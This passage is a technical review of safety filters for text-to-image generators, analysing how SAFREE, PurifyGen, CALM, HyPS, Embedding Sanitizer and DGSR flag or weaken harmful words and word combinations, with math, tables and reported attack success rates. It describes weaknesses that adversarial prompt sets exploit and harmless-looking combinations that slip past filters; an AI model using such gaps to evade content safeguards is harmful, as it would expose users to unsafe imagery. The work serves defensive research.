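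Mild prompts have the opposite problem. The token (0.3, 0.95) leans slightly towards the banned axis. In an innocent prompt with two copies of (0, 1), its distance is 1.0, which is 2.6% above the others' 0.975 and enough for the rule to flag it. If the harmful token (1, 0.2) replaces one of the (0, 1) tokens, the distance for (0.3, 0.95) falls to 0.6, well below the others' mean of 0.775, and the rule no longer flags it.

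The length of the prompt matters too. Suppose every token has a residual of length 1 in the same direction, except for one token whose residual in that direction has length *r*. Leaving out this token gives a distance of 1, and leaving out any other gives (*N* − 2 + *r*)/(*N* − 1). The rule therefore flags it only if

*r* < (*N* − 1)/1.01 − (*N* − 2).

In a four-token prompt, the cutoff is 0.97, so the rule flags a token that barely differs from its neighbours. The cutoff falls to 0.81 at 20 tokens and 0.27 at 75. From 102 tokens upwards, the rule can't flag a token even if it has no residual. CLIP doesn't accept prompts that long, but some newer encoders accept hundreds of tokens.

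Yoon and colleagues define *N* only as the token length and don't specify whether it includes padding. If the average included all 77 positions and the padding behaved like ordinary tokens, the cutoff would be about 0.25 for every prompt. The same α would then be much stricter for short prompts.

The paper uses α = 0.01 in all its experiments and presents this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of α. This shows that one value can work for several banned concepts, but showing that other values also work would have required varying α.

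These calculations all follow the published formula, but software called SAFREE may behave differently. The documentation for eval-learn's *SAFREE*, a version in a third-party testing toolkit, describes α as a factor that shrinks the banned concept's embedding. Under that definition, 0.01 would be a very strong setting rather than a 1% margin.

### Evidence that SAFREE's flags matter

Yoon and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing the flagged tokens with a null embedding, which carries no content. The attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 43.0% on P4D, a set of prompts from an automated attack on image generators, and from 95.7% to 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion. The flagged tokens evidently included many that the attacks depended on.

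They didn't report what happens when the system replaces the same number of tokens at random. That comparison would have helped, because a 1% margin may flag a large share of the tokens in a short prompt, and many attack prompts stop working when enough of their tokens change.

SAFREE also reports how far whole prompts lie from the nudity subspace. Prompts from Ring-A-Bell, another attack set, tended to lie closer to it than COCO captions did, and they produced pictures that an automatic nudity detector scored higher. This supports the idea that distance from the subspace is related to harm. But Ring-A-Bell searches for strings whose embeddings contain the banned concept, so its prompts would be expected to lie nearby. COCO captions describe everyday photographs, which makes them much easier to tell apart from nudity prompts than captions about breastfeeding or life drawing would be. The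 comparison also uses the distance itself, whereas SAFREE's token rule uses only how a distance compares with others in the same prompt.

### PurifyGen's two lists

PurifyGen, by Cao and colleagues, judges each token separately, comparing it with a list of clean concepts, such as "purity" and "modesty", as well as a list of toxic ones. A token is risky if it is at least as close to the toxic list as to the clean one.

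The paper defines the two distances for a token **p** as (*I* − *C*)**p** and (*I* − *R*)**p**, where the columns of *C* and *R* are the embeddings of the toxic and clean phrases. These formulas don't work as written, because *I* has 768 rows and columns while *C* and *R* have only one column per phrase, so they can't be subtracted from *I*. The formulas would also produce vectors, but the test compares two numbers.

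Cao and colleagues describe *I* − *C* as a projector, which suggests what they intended. If *C* and *R* stand for the projection matrices *P*_C and *P*_R, and the test compares lengths, then a token is risky if

‖(*I* − *P*_C)**p**‖ ≤ ‖(*I* − *P*_R)**p**‖.

By the Pythagorean theorem, this is the same as ‖*P*_C**p**‖ ≥ ‖*P*_R**p**‖, so the token is risky if its toxic part is at least as long as its clean part. Unlike SAFREE, this test uses the part of the token that lies inside the concept subspace, and the other tokens in the prompt affect the result only through the encoder.

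Cao and colleagues call a more obvious test, the cosine similarity between the token and each toxic phrase, unreliable. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They argue that an embedding with hundreds of dimensions can be close to both safe and unsafe directions, or to neither. "Body", for example, might be close to "pornography" because both concern people, and just as close to "modesty". Comparing the two lists helps with words like this.

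The comparison is less informative for words that are close to neither list. Suppose the toxic axis is (1, 0, 0) and the clean axis is (0, 1, 0). A token at (0.06, 0.05, 1) is nearly perpendicular to both, but the test labels it risky because its toxic part is slightly longer. A token at (0.70, 0.71, 0) counts as safe despite its large toxic part. An exact tie counts as risky, even when both parts are zero. Words such as "a" and "gets" probably lie far from both lists, so tiny differences may decide their labels. A simple remedy would be to require a minimum length for the toxic part.

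PurifyGen's test is also closer to cosine similarity than you would expect from the criticism. Dividing ‖*P*_C**p**‖ by the length of **p** gives the cosine of the angle between the token and the toxic subspace, so the test compares two cosines. Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, it measures each angle to a whole subspace rather than to a single phrase. This matters for a token that combines several banned ideas. If the toxic phrases are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the token (1, 1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.71 with each phrase but lies entirely inside the subspace they span.

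When Cao and colleagues switched off the token test, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell rose from 12.6% to 28.5%, and the CLIPScore for ordinary captions fell from 30.1 to 28.0. The lower CLIPScore makes sense if the system edits every token without the test, including harmless ones. The higher attack success rate is harder to explain, because editing every token should remove at least as much harm, and they don't discuss it. Without an explanation, this result is weak evidence that the test finds the right words.

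### The choice of phrases

Both tests depend on the list of banned terms. If a provider bans "Van Gogh", the test detects "Starry Night" only if the encoder places the two close enough together. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can still fail when a prompt implies harmful content without stating it. Language can also matter, and *InGuard* lists banned terms in both English and Chinese.

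A list can also ban things its writer never intended, because a subspace contains the differences between phrases as well as what they have in common. Suppose a list includes "a bleeding man" and "a bleeding woman", with the invented embeddings (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0). The first axis represents blood and the second separates men from women. Subtracting the second phrase from the first and multiplying by five gives (0, 1, 0), which lies in the concept subspace but has no blood component. Its cosines with the two phrases are only about 0.1 and −0.1, but a projection test would treat it as wholly inside the banned idea. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping only the strongest directions in the list.

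Park and colleagues studied how much the list matters for real embeddings. For each of the seven I2P categories, they wrote 30 harmful phrases and matching harmless ones. They then drew two separate sets of phrases for the same category, built a subspace from each, and measured the angles between the two subspaces. With small sets the angles were large, so two people who each wrote a short list for "violence" could end up banning different things. Larger sets gave smaller angles, but even then the subspaces for harmful categories were no more stable than those for harmless categories built the same way.

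The seven categories also had little in common. The angles between their subspaces were more like those between unrelated harmless topics than those between groups of dog breeds, which Park and colleagues used as an example of a coherent family. As expected, then, a subspace built from six of the categories captured much less of the seventh than of the six, and adding dimensions didn't close the gap. This is a serious problem for a single list meant to catch every kind of harm, but it matters less for a filter that targets only nudity and has a long list of phrases about it.

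Adding more phrases makes harmless words more likely to overlap with the subspace. Park and colleagues estimated the effective rank of their lists, roughly the number of directions over which the phrases spread, at about 22 for a single category of 30 phrases and 187 for all seven categories together. Most new phrases therefore added something close to a new direction. For a random vector with 768 numbers, a subspace of 30 dimensions contains about 4% of the squared length on average, and one of 210 dimensions contains about 27%. The number of phrases matters for PurifyGen too, since a longer toxic list would make more words look toxic. Cao and colleagues avoid this by giving both lists the same number of phrases.

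The harmless words most at risk are those that resemble harmful ones. Park and colleagues collected such neighbours from combat sports, historical conflict, action entertainment and medical emergencies. A simple linear classifier trained to separate harmful terms from ordinary ones detected 94.5% of new harmful terms, but it also flagged 27.0% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms. These rates show how close the two kinds of meaning lie in the embedding space, though they are not SAFREE's rates, because it uses a different rule. When Park and colleagues removed the subspace from each embedding, the harmless neighbours changed more than other harmless terms did, and the damage grew as the subspace was given more dimensions. They found the same trends with T5 and a larger version of CLIP.

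All of this work used embeddings of isolated phrases, so it tests the geometry behind SAFREE, not which words SAFREE flags in full prompts. Park and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, CALM, which pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless counterpart. For each category, CALM subtracts each harmless embedding from its harmful counterpart and averages the differences to get a single direction **q** from safe to unsafe. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two phrases in a pair share, such as a reference to a human body.

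CALM first checks whether the whole prompt lies closer to the harmful or the harmless side of the pairs. If no category looks harmful, it changes nothing. Otherwise it picks up to three categories and flags every token whose cosine with a chosen **q** is above −0.05. This threshold doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, so CALM, unlike SAFREE's rule, can flag every word in a prompt that is harmful throughout.

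The threshold is slightly negative, however, so CALM also flags tokens at right angles to **q**, which have nothing to do with the banned idea. It moves such a token by only about 5% of its length, but many neutral words are probably in this group. Protecting harmless requests therefore depends mostly on the check on the whole prompt. That check uses a list of pairs, which Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write before they ran any tests.

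## Do these methods point to the right words?

A classifier can rely on a word that adds no harm to the picture, such as "artstation". Whether the classifier relied on a highly ranked word is therefore a separate question from whether that word makes the picture harmful. Only the second question applies to SAFREE, PurifyGen and CALM, because they have no classifier to explain.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only them

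Two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, address the first question. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, took them from an earlier benchmark and applied them to classifiers of hate speech. Let *m*(*x*) be the classifier's probability that a text *x* is harmful, and let *r* be the highest-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*),

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone).

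Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier assigns a 0.95 probability of harm to "a man gets killed", 0.10 to "a man gets", and 0.93 to "killed" alone. The comprehensiveness of "killed" is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and a high value means that the classifier's verdict depends on the word. Its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, where a low value is better because it means the word alone is enough to produce the verdict.

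Comprehensiveness favours leave-one-out because, for a single word, it equals SafeGuider's leave-one-out score. Removing the word lowers the probability of harm by as much as it raises the safety score. No other method can therefore score higher when choosing one word, even if leave-one-out picks a harmless word such as "artstation". The comparison is fairer for groups of words, because leave-one-out can miss a pair such as "nude" and "naked" that another method would select together.

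Both measures also require the classifier to judge fragments such as "a man gets", which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### The evidence from image-safety research

Maljkovic and colleagues support HyPS with a word cloud of the top-scoring word from each ViSU prompt that HyPE had flagged. The most frequent words, shown largest, were plainly harmful, so the researchers concluded that the system wasn't relying on accidental patterns.

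The word cloud is good evidence that HyPS often picks explicit words, but it doesn't show how often HyPS is wrong. If HyPS chose "naked" in 300 prompts and a different harmless word in each of 300 others, "naked" would dominate the cloud and each mistake would be too small to read. Even so, the clouds of the top two words per prompt include "legs" and "woman". Maljkovic and colleagues explain that these words appear alongside clearly harmful ones. That may be why they score highly, but an editor that changes two words per prompt would still change "woman".

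One version of HyPS accounts for such mistakes. Before a language model replaces a flagged word, the system checks whether it appears in a public list of more than 1,400 explicit terms. If it doesn't, the system instructs the model to treat the word as possibly safe and keep it unless the context makes it harmful.

Maljkovic and colleagues also ran something close to a comprehensiveness test. HyPE stopped flagging 85% of the prompts after HyPS deleted their most influential words. The test used HyPE both to guide the choice of words and to check the result, so it bears only on the first question. As with SAFREE's flags, deleting random words instead would be a useful comparison.

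Qiu and colleagues report Embedding Sanitizer's scores for a handful of prompts. The scores are encouraging for words the method was not trained on, such as "naked". But a token in "porn star" scores only 0.30, less than half the score for "person" after "nude", so any threshold low enough to catch that token would also flag "person".

Qi and colleagues measured how much of the end marker's attention in the text encoder goes to meaningful words, and report that this attention becomes more focused in deeper layers. For COCO captions, the share rose only from 81.3% in the first six layers to 82.1% in the last six. Their example words are "man", "umbrella" and "walking", so the measure concerns meaning in general, not harm.

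None of this compares a system's choices with human ones, and no published test of these methods appears to use image prompts in which people marked the harmful words. *MJ-Bench* (2024), a test of models that judge generated images, comes close. GPT-3.5 removed the one or two most toxic words from I2P prompts, SDXL generated an image from each version, and human experts checked the pairs of images. But because the experts were judging images, they had no reason to object if GPT-3.5 also removed a harmless word. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), annotators checked 1,000 generated captions but judged each caption as a whole.

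### Toxic comments, where people did mark the words

The closest human evidence comes from online comments. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic parts of 10,629 posts that raters had already judged toxic. The plan was for seven people to highlight the words responsible in each post, but some posts had as few as two. A character counted as toxic if most of a post's raters had highlighted it.

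The raters agreed moderately well. On a first sample of 35 posts, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.61 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It stayed above 0.55 in larger samples.

Most teams trained on the highlighted words. Others trained a classifier on whole posts labelled toxic or not, then used attribution to find the toxic words, as SafeGuider and HyPS do for prompts. The score is F1, calculated on characters.

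| System | Human labels it learned from | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | Marked words | 70.8 |
| Best word list | Marked words | 65.0 |
| BERT classifier with SHAP | Whole posts | 59.9 |
| Logistic regression with LIME | Whole posts | 58.9 |
| LSTM classifier with attention | Whole posts | 50.1 |
| LSTM classifier with input erasure | Whole posts | 38.3 |
| Random characters | None | 12.2 |

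SHAP and LIME both test many versions of a text with different words missing. Input erasure masks words to see how the classifier's output changes, so it is the method most similar to leave-one-out. It did worst of the attribution methods, 12 points below attention in the same team's report. Pavlopoulos and colleagues write that methods that treat the classifier as a black box beat attention, but their own figures for input erasure contradict this. The input erasure result comes from a single entry that used an older type of network, so SafeGuider's ranking could be much better.

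The word list succeeded because most marked passages were single words, and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot" appeared hundreds of times. Image prompts describe scenes, often in indirect language, so attribution would probably do worse on them than on comments.

Some toxic posts contained no passage that most raters had marked, but many systems highlighted something anyway. An editor that always changes the top-scoring word would make the same mistake when no single word makes the prompt harmful.

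Mathew and colleagues' HateXplain dataset has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, annotators marked the words that justified the label, an average of about 5.5 per post.

More accurate classifiers didn't necessarily rely on the marked words. Mathew and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, with and without the human marks. Adding the marks raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 69.8%, but the overlap between the words it attended to most and the marked words fell from an F1 of 0.50 to 0.41. In a less accurate recurrent network, the marks raised both accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.9%, and overlap, from 0.37 to 0.51.

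*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) introduced a later method, which penalises a classifier when its attention departs from the human marks. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of it in *Disagreeing Rationales*. The best match with the human marks on HateXplain was 0.68, compared with 0.41 for the original BERT model trained on the marks. But comprehensiveness was about the same, at 0.41 compared with 0.42, so the new classifier's chosen words looked much more sensible to people but were no more important to its decision.

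The human answers aren't fully reliable either. Muscato and colleagues report that agreement on the marked words in HateXplain is 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect. They argue that such disagreement can be reasonable, and that a word's weight should reflect how many annotators chose it instead of depending on a majority vote. But some of the labels may be wrong. In the 2025 work on aligning attention, two specialists reviewed the 597 test posts on which the classifier and the human label disagreed, and found problems in 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test set. They didn't review the posts on which the two agreed.

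Researchers have since had people mark words in other languages. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets in Vietnamese, Persian and Brazilian Portuguese, among others, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds Hindi and Telugu. These datasets cover hate speech, though, and a similar dataset of image prompts would also need examples of gore, nudity and self-harm.

### Why "suit" scores higher than "birthday"

In "a person in a birthday suit", Embedding Sanitizer gives "suit" a high score and the other words low ones. The likely reason is CLIP's causal mask, which lets each word's embedding draw only on that word and the ones before it. The embedding for "birthday" therefore represents only an ordinary birthday, and the encoder can't represent the idiom until it reaches "suit". Qiu and colleagues found that "birthday suit" has a cosine similarity of 0.61 with "nude", compared with 0.13 for "formal suit".

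"Suit" is therefore a sensible choice for an embedding edit, because its row contains the nudity. For a text edit, "birthday" is the better word to delete, because that leaves "a person in a suit", which is safe and grammatical, while deleting "suit" leaves "a person in a birthday", which hardly makes sense as a request. Leave-one-out would probably give both words high scores, since removing either one breaks the idiom.

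Embedding Sanitizer's training encourages this spread to neighbouring words. Swapping "nude" for "dressed" in a training prompt also changes every later row, so the network has to edit those rows too, including the row for a harmless word like "person", to make the two versions match. If this explains the high score for "person" after "nude", the score should fall in "a person who is nude", where "person" comes first, which would be easy to test.

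### Sensitive words in harmless prompts

The benign prompts that Qi and colleagues collected include the bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and a medical simulation in which students practise treating gunshot wounds. A blocklist could catch both prompts. SafeGuider ranks words only in prompts that its recogniser has flagged, so if the recogniser correctly judges these two safe, SafeGuider does not change "nude" or "gunshot".

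That protection disappears when a prompt also asks for something harmful. If a user asks for a bridesmaid in a nude-toned dress being stabbed, the first check should flag the prompt, and the editor then has to edit either "nude" or "stabbed". If it changes "nude", the dress may change colour while the stabbing stays. Prompts like this would be a hard test for word-level methods, because recognising sensitive words isn't enough to pass.

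Hate-speech classifiers have a similar problem with words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which often appear in attacks but are harmless in themselves. Mathew and colleagues measured how reliably a classifier ranks toxic posts that don't mention a given group above normal posts that do. Training on words that people had marked improved BERT's score from 0.709 to 0.745. Although they report that such training reduced bias on every measure, the recurrent network's score on this one fell from 0.662 to 0.636. Human marks may help a classifier separate sensitive words from harmful ones, but not reliably.

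The medical prompt has a harmless purpose, but the picture might still show a bloody wound. Whether to change "gunshot" depends partly on what the generator draws.

### Tracing a word into the picture

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a way to map each word to the pixels it influences. DAAM enlarges a word's cross-attention weights to the size of the picture and adds them up across all layers and denoising steps to produce a heat map. To outline the region, it keeps the pixels whose value is at least some fraction of the map's maximum, and 40% worked best.

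To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from COCO captions and outlined by hand the objects the captions named. They scored each map by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. The average score was 61% across all nouns, compared with 21% for selecting the whole picture and 72% for CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects. Human raters also rated the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for adverbs and numerals closer to "fair".

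The maps are less precise for some of the words that matter most here. Tang and colleagues found that the maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they modify. When the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed. "Nude" and "bloody" are adjectives, so their maps may cover much more than the harmful region.

DAAM also follows the embedding at a word's position, so in "a nude person" the map for "person" may partly reflect "nude". Maps of individual words leave out the influence of the end marker. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) tries to sharpen the maps by using only selected attention heads (the parallel units in each layer) instead of averaging them all. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still cautions that attention maps aren't true outlines of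 objects.

Newer generators may need a different kind of map. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in FLUX.1-dev using ten prompts. The text strongly influenced the picture only in the first three steps, after which regions of the picture attended mostly to one another. Steps in which the words matter little could therefore dominate a map that adds up every step.

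Their own safety system compares patches of the unfinished picture with stored examples from unsafe pictures, instead of looking for harmful words. It then restricts the flow of information into the patches that match. This also works when the harm comes from a photograph the user has asked the system to edit, where the prompt may contain no harmful words.

A heat map shows where a word influenced the picture, but not whether the harm would disappear without it. The direct test is to remove the word and generate the picture again. One picture of each version isn't enough, because Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to the input produced very different pictures. The original prompt may also produce a picture without the harm. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people who judged pictures made from deliberately harmful prompts found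 problematic violence in 89.2% of those from gore prompts, but problematic sexual content in only 47.6% of those from sexual prompts and self-harm in 34.5% of those from self-harm prompts.

A proper test would generate many pictures with and without the word and compare how often harm appears. If about half of the pictures are harmful, 200 pictures from each version of the prompt give a standard error of about five percentage points on the difference, so a ten-point drop would be barely detectable. Testing every word of a ten-word prompt this way would take 2,200 pictures, or about two and a half hours at four seconds each. This is far too slow for a live service, but researchers could do it for a few hundred prompts and use the results to check the faster methods.

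## What if the harm lies in how words combine?

A knife is harmless in a picture of a chef cutting vegetables, but not in a picture of an attack. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, use this example to argue that safety systems should look for dangerous relations between words, not just dangerous words. A system that suppresses every knife also spoils the cooking scene, which may then show the chef cutting vegetables with bare hands.

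The knife is an easier case than some, because an attack usually comes with a verb such as "stab" that a word-level method can find. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents 51 pairs of things that are harmless separately but not together. A prompt can combine them without using any word that would belong on a list of banned terms. For example, a syringe is an ordinary medical object and white powder could be flour, but a picture of both suggests drug use. Similarly, a child in an arcade can suggest underage gambling.

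### Why one score per word fails

Suppose a classifier gives "a syringe beside white powder" a harm score of 1, and gives 0 if either object is missing. Deleting "syringe" lowers the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives "syringe" full credit for the harm. "White powder" gets full credit for the same reason. An editor that changes every high-scoring word would remove both objects, although removing one would have been enough.

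Synonyms cause the opposite error. Leave-one-out gives both adjectives in "a nude, naked man" a score of 0, so the editor may change neither.

The Shapley value divides the credit more evenly. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to share a team's gains among its members. For a prompt, we add the words one at a time in some order and record how much each word raises the harm score when it joins. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score for a set of words *S*, and the prompt has *n* words, the value for word *i* is

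φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*.

With "syringe" and "white powder", whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each averages ½ across the two orders. With "nude" and "naked", whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages ½.

The credit now adds up to the classifier's score, but the two prompts have identical Shapley values and need different edits. Deleting either object makes the syringe prompt safe, while the other prompt stays harmful until both adjectives are deleted. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain that the Shapley value averages many contributions, only one of which is the effect of changing one input in the full prompt, so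 the average doesn't correspond to any specific action. Integrated gradients have the same problem. They give each input ½ for two synonyms and also for the product *x*₁*x*₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Thresholds make this worse. Kumar and colleagues note that if only the complete set has a nonzero score, Shapley values divide that score evenly among its members. If a harmful meaning needed five words and scored 1, each word would get 0.2. An editor that ignored scores below 0.5 would leave the prompt unchanged, even though deleting any one of the five words would make it safe.

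Shapley values do help when one word is more important than the others. Suppose a prompt mentions white powder, a syringe and a needle, and is harmful only when the powder appears with at least one of the other two. Shapley values correctly rank the powder first, giving it ⅔ and the others ⅙ each. Leave-one-out also ranks it first, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and needs far fewer runs of the classifier. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of words, or 1,024 subsets for ten words and about a million for twenty. SHAP, which did well at finding toxic words in online comments, estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

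Other researchers have found more general problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, without strong extra assumptions, a family of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be assumed to beat random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a changed input. An editor needs to know that response, but a text editor can measure it directly by running the classifier again on the edited prompt, as SafeGuider does during its search.

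The scores also depend on how the method defines a word's absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method assumes some such definition. Deleting "white" from "a syringe beside white powder" leaves a powder that could still suggest drugs. Replacing "white" with "cocoa" probably removes that suggestion, so "white" would score higher under replacement than under deletion.

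### Scoring pairs of words

A score for the pair can separate the two toy cases. For two words, the interaction is

*v*(both) − *v*(first alone) − *v*(second alone) + *v*(neither).

| | Syringe and white powder (both needed) | Nude and naked (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
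| Smallest edit that makes the prompt safe | Change either | Change both |

A positive interaction means that the words create harm together, and a negative one means that they duplicate each other. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends Shapley's idea to groups of inputs up to a chosen size. A twenty-word prompt has 190 pairs, so a system could score them all, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size.

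*Faith-Shap* (2022), a later method of this kind, includes an example in which a classifier gave a high score to a sentence about being "completely blown away" by *Satya*. The pair "blown" and "away" contributed 0.293 to the score, while "blown" alone contributed 0.146 and "away" alone wasn't among the top fifteen contributions. The same approach could in principle identify another idiom, "birthday suit", as a unit, which would avoid a choice between "birthday" and "suit".

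Even a perfect interaction score wouldn't show which word to change. If a prompt contains a syringe and powder, the powder should go when the user wants a picture for a vaccination leaflet, but the syringe should go when they want a baking scene. The classifier's scores are the same in both cases.

### When the classifier misses the combination

These scores don't help if the classifier misses the harmful combination, and Zhang and colleagues found that safety filters often miss them. The checker that ships with Stable Diffusion detected none of the harmful combinations they generated, and LLaVA-Guard, a larger model that checks images, detected 47%. NSFW-T, which checks the prompt instead, detected 83%, but its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples.

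Training on combinations helped mainly with familiar ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained two image detectors on half of their examples, the detectors found 91% and 85% of the harmful pictures in the other half. When tested only on pairs absent from training, they found 68% and 70%.

General-purpose AI models may be better than dedicated filters at detecting harmful combinations. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested whether moderation systems detect when harmless pictures become harmful side by side. OpenAI's dedicated moderation filter caught 16% of the harmful combinations, GPT-5.4 caught 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and might do better.

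Better image generators can make the problem more visible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful combination for 59% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts, but mostly because it failed to draw both objects. When it did draw both, it avoided the harm only 15% of the time. FLUX.1 drew both objects for 99% of the prompts and avoided the harm for under 2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLUX.1 because the researchers kept only prompts for which it produced a matching picture.

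### How Dynamic Graph Semantic Recomposition works

Gong and colleagues' system, Dynamic Graph Semantic Recomposition (DGSR), looks for risky relations while the picture is forming. It adds a small network to a frozen generator and rebuilds a graph of the prompt at selected denoising steps and layers.

DGSR first divides the prompt into phrases, which become the nodes of the graph. "Another person" is one node, for example, while words such as "the" don't get a node. The generator still receives the original prompt. For each phrase, DGSR then uses the generator's attention to map where that phrase affects the unfinished picture.

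The maps supply the edges of the graph. DGSR measures how far apart two maps are with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. If the distance is *d*, on a scale where the picture is one unit wide, the edge has the weight

*w* = exp(−*d*/0.10).

Two phrases have a weight of 0.61 if their maps are 0.05 apart, and less than 0.01 if their maps are 0.5 apart. Maps can therefore count as close without overlapping, as the maps for a hand and the knife next to it might.

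A graph neural network judges which pairs of phrases are dangerous. Closeness can't show this, since a knife is also close to the bread it slices. Each node holds numbers describing a phrase's meaning, the part of the picture it affects, and how concentrated the effect is. In two rounds, the network updates each edge using the nodes at its ends, then updates each node using its edges. It then gives every ordered pair of phrases a risk score *R* between 0 and 1. Five phrases produce 20 scores, because knife → stab and stab → knife count separately.

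DGSR averages the highest tenth of these scores and leaves the generator alone if the average is below a threshold, which is 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev. Otherwise it makes two changes:

- It weakens whole phrases. If the riskiest relation that starts from "knife" has a score of 0.8, DGSR multiplies the numbers representing "knife" by 0.2.
- It lowers a phrase's attention in particular parts of the picture. At position *p*, the penalty for phrase *i* is Σⱼ *A*ₚⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ, where *A*ₚⱼ is the share of attention that *p* gives to phrase *j*. "Knife" therefore loses more attention where "stab" is also active.

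The first change weakens "knife" throughout the picture, including on a chopping board, so DGSR is less selective than its description as a relation-level method suggests. The local penalty is more precise but milder. The attention shares add up to 1 and no risk score exceeds 1, so the penalty can't exceed 1. Subtracting it before the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares, can lower the ratio of one phrase's share to another's by at most about 63%.

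### Teaching it which relations are risky

Gong and colleagues trained the network on matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. One pair describes a man and a woman in a kitchen beside a loaf of bread. In the unsafe version the man uses a knife to stab the woman, and in the safe version he uses it to slice the bread. Training raises the scores for knife → stab and stab → woman, and lowers those for knife → slice and slice → bread. It also adds a penalty unless the unsafe relations' average score is at least 0.3 higher than the safe relations' average.

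The full training has three stages. The network first learns to classify whole graphs as safe or unsafe, then learns from the matched relations. Finally, it learns to make the generator's response to an unsafe prompt resemble its response to the safe partner, without changing its response to ordinary prompts.

### What DGSR achieved

On FLUX.1-dev, Gong and colleagues compared DGSR with eight other methods, using four sets of prompts for each of three harms (nudity, violence and blood). DGSR had the lowest attack success rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were nudity on Ring-A-Bell, where the erasure method ESD had a rate of 11.0% and DGSR 19.8%, and violence on I2P, where another erasure method, EraseAnything, had a slightly lower rate. DGSR's rates ranged from 3.2% for nudity on I2P to 58.0% for violence on UnlearnDiffAtk, a set of automated attacks. More than half of those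 violence attacks therefore succeeded, even though DGSR had the lowest rate of the nine methods there.

For video, DGSR's headline result is 41.2% fewer unsafe frames than the best rival in each test. This figure combines a reduction of about 53% on the generator Wan2.2 with one of only 14% on Open-Sora, going by the published rates. On Open-Sora, a rival method did slightly better than DGSR on the gore prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

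The most relevant test for the knife problem used 180 new pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair shared the same people, objects and setting but differed in the key action or its target. A vision-language model judged the pictures. Gong and colleagues looked at cases where the unmodified generator had drawn both the harmful act and the important shared content. DGSR removed the act and kept all of that content in 70.4% of these cases, more than any of the three competing methods. It also drew the harmless interactions nearly as reliably as the unmodified generator.

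These pairs don't fully isolate relations, because they can differ by a word such as "stab", which carries much of the harm by itself. A word-level method could also do well by finding "stab" and leaving "knife" alone. A stricter test would replace one harmless phrase with another, such as changing "a syringe beside a vaccine vial" to "a syringe beside white powder".

Gong and colleagues also removed parts of DGSR and repeated the violence tests. Averaging their four results for each version gives:

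| Version of DGSR | Average attack success rate for violence |
|---|---|
| Full system | 45.3% |
| Without weakening whole phrases | 51.4% |
| Without the local attention penalty | 53.5% |
| Each pair scored without its neighbours | 53.7% |
| Fixed policy for relations | 60.2% |
| Graph built from text alone | 62.2% |

The large loss with a text-only graph supports looking at the unfinished picture. But without either of its two interventions, DGSR did no better than EraseAnything, which doesn't model relations and averaged about 51%. DGSR still changed harmless pictures less, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for EraseAnything (1 means identical).

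### What DGSR needs, and what it may miss

DGSR has to read and change the generator's internal attention, so a company that uses someone else's generator through an API can't add it. It also slows generation down. A picture took 5.1 seconds with DGSR and 3.5 with ESD, which changes the weights in advance and should add no work during generation.

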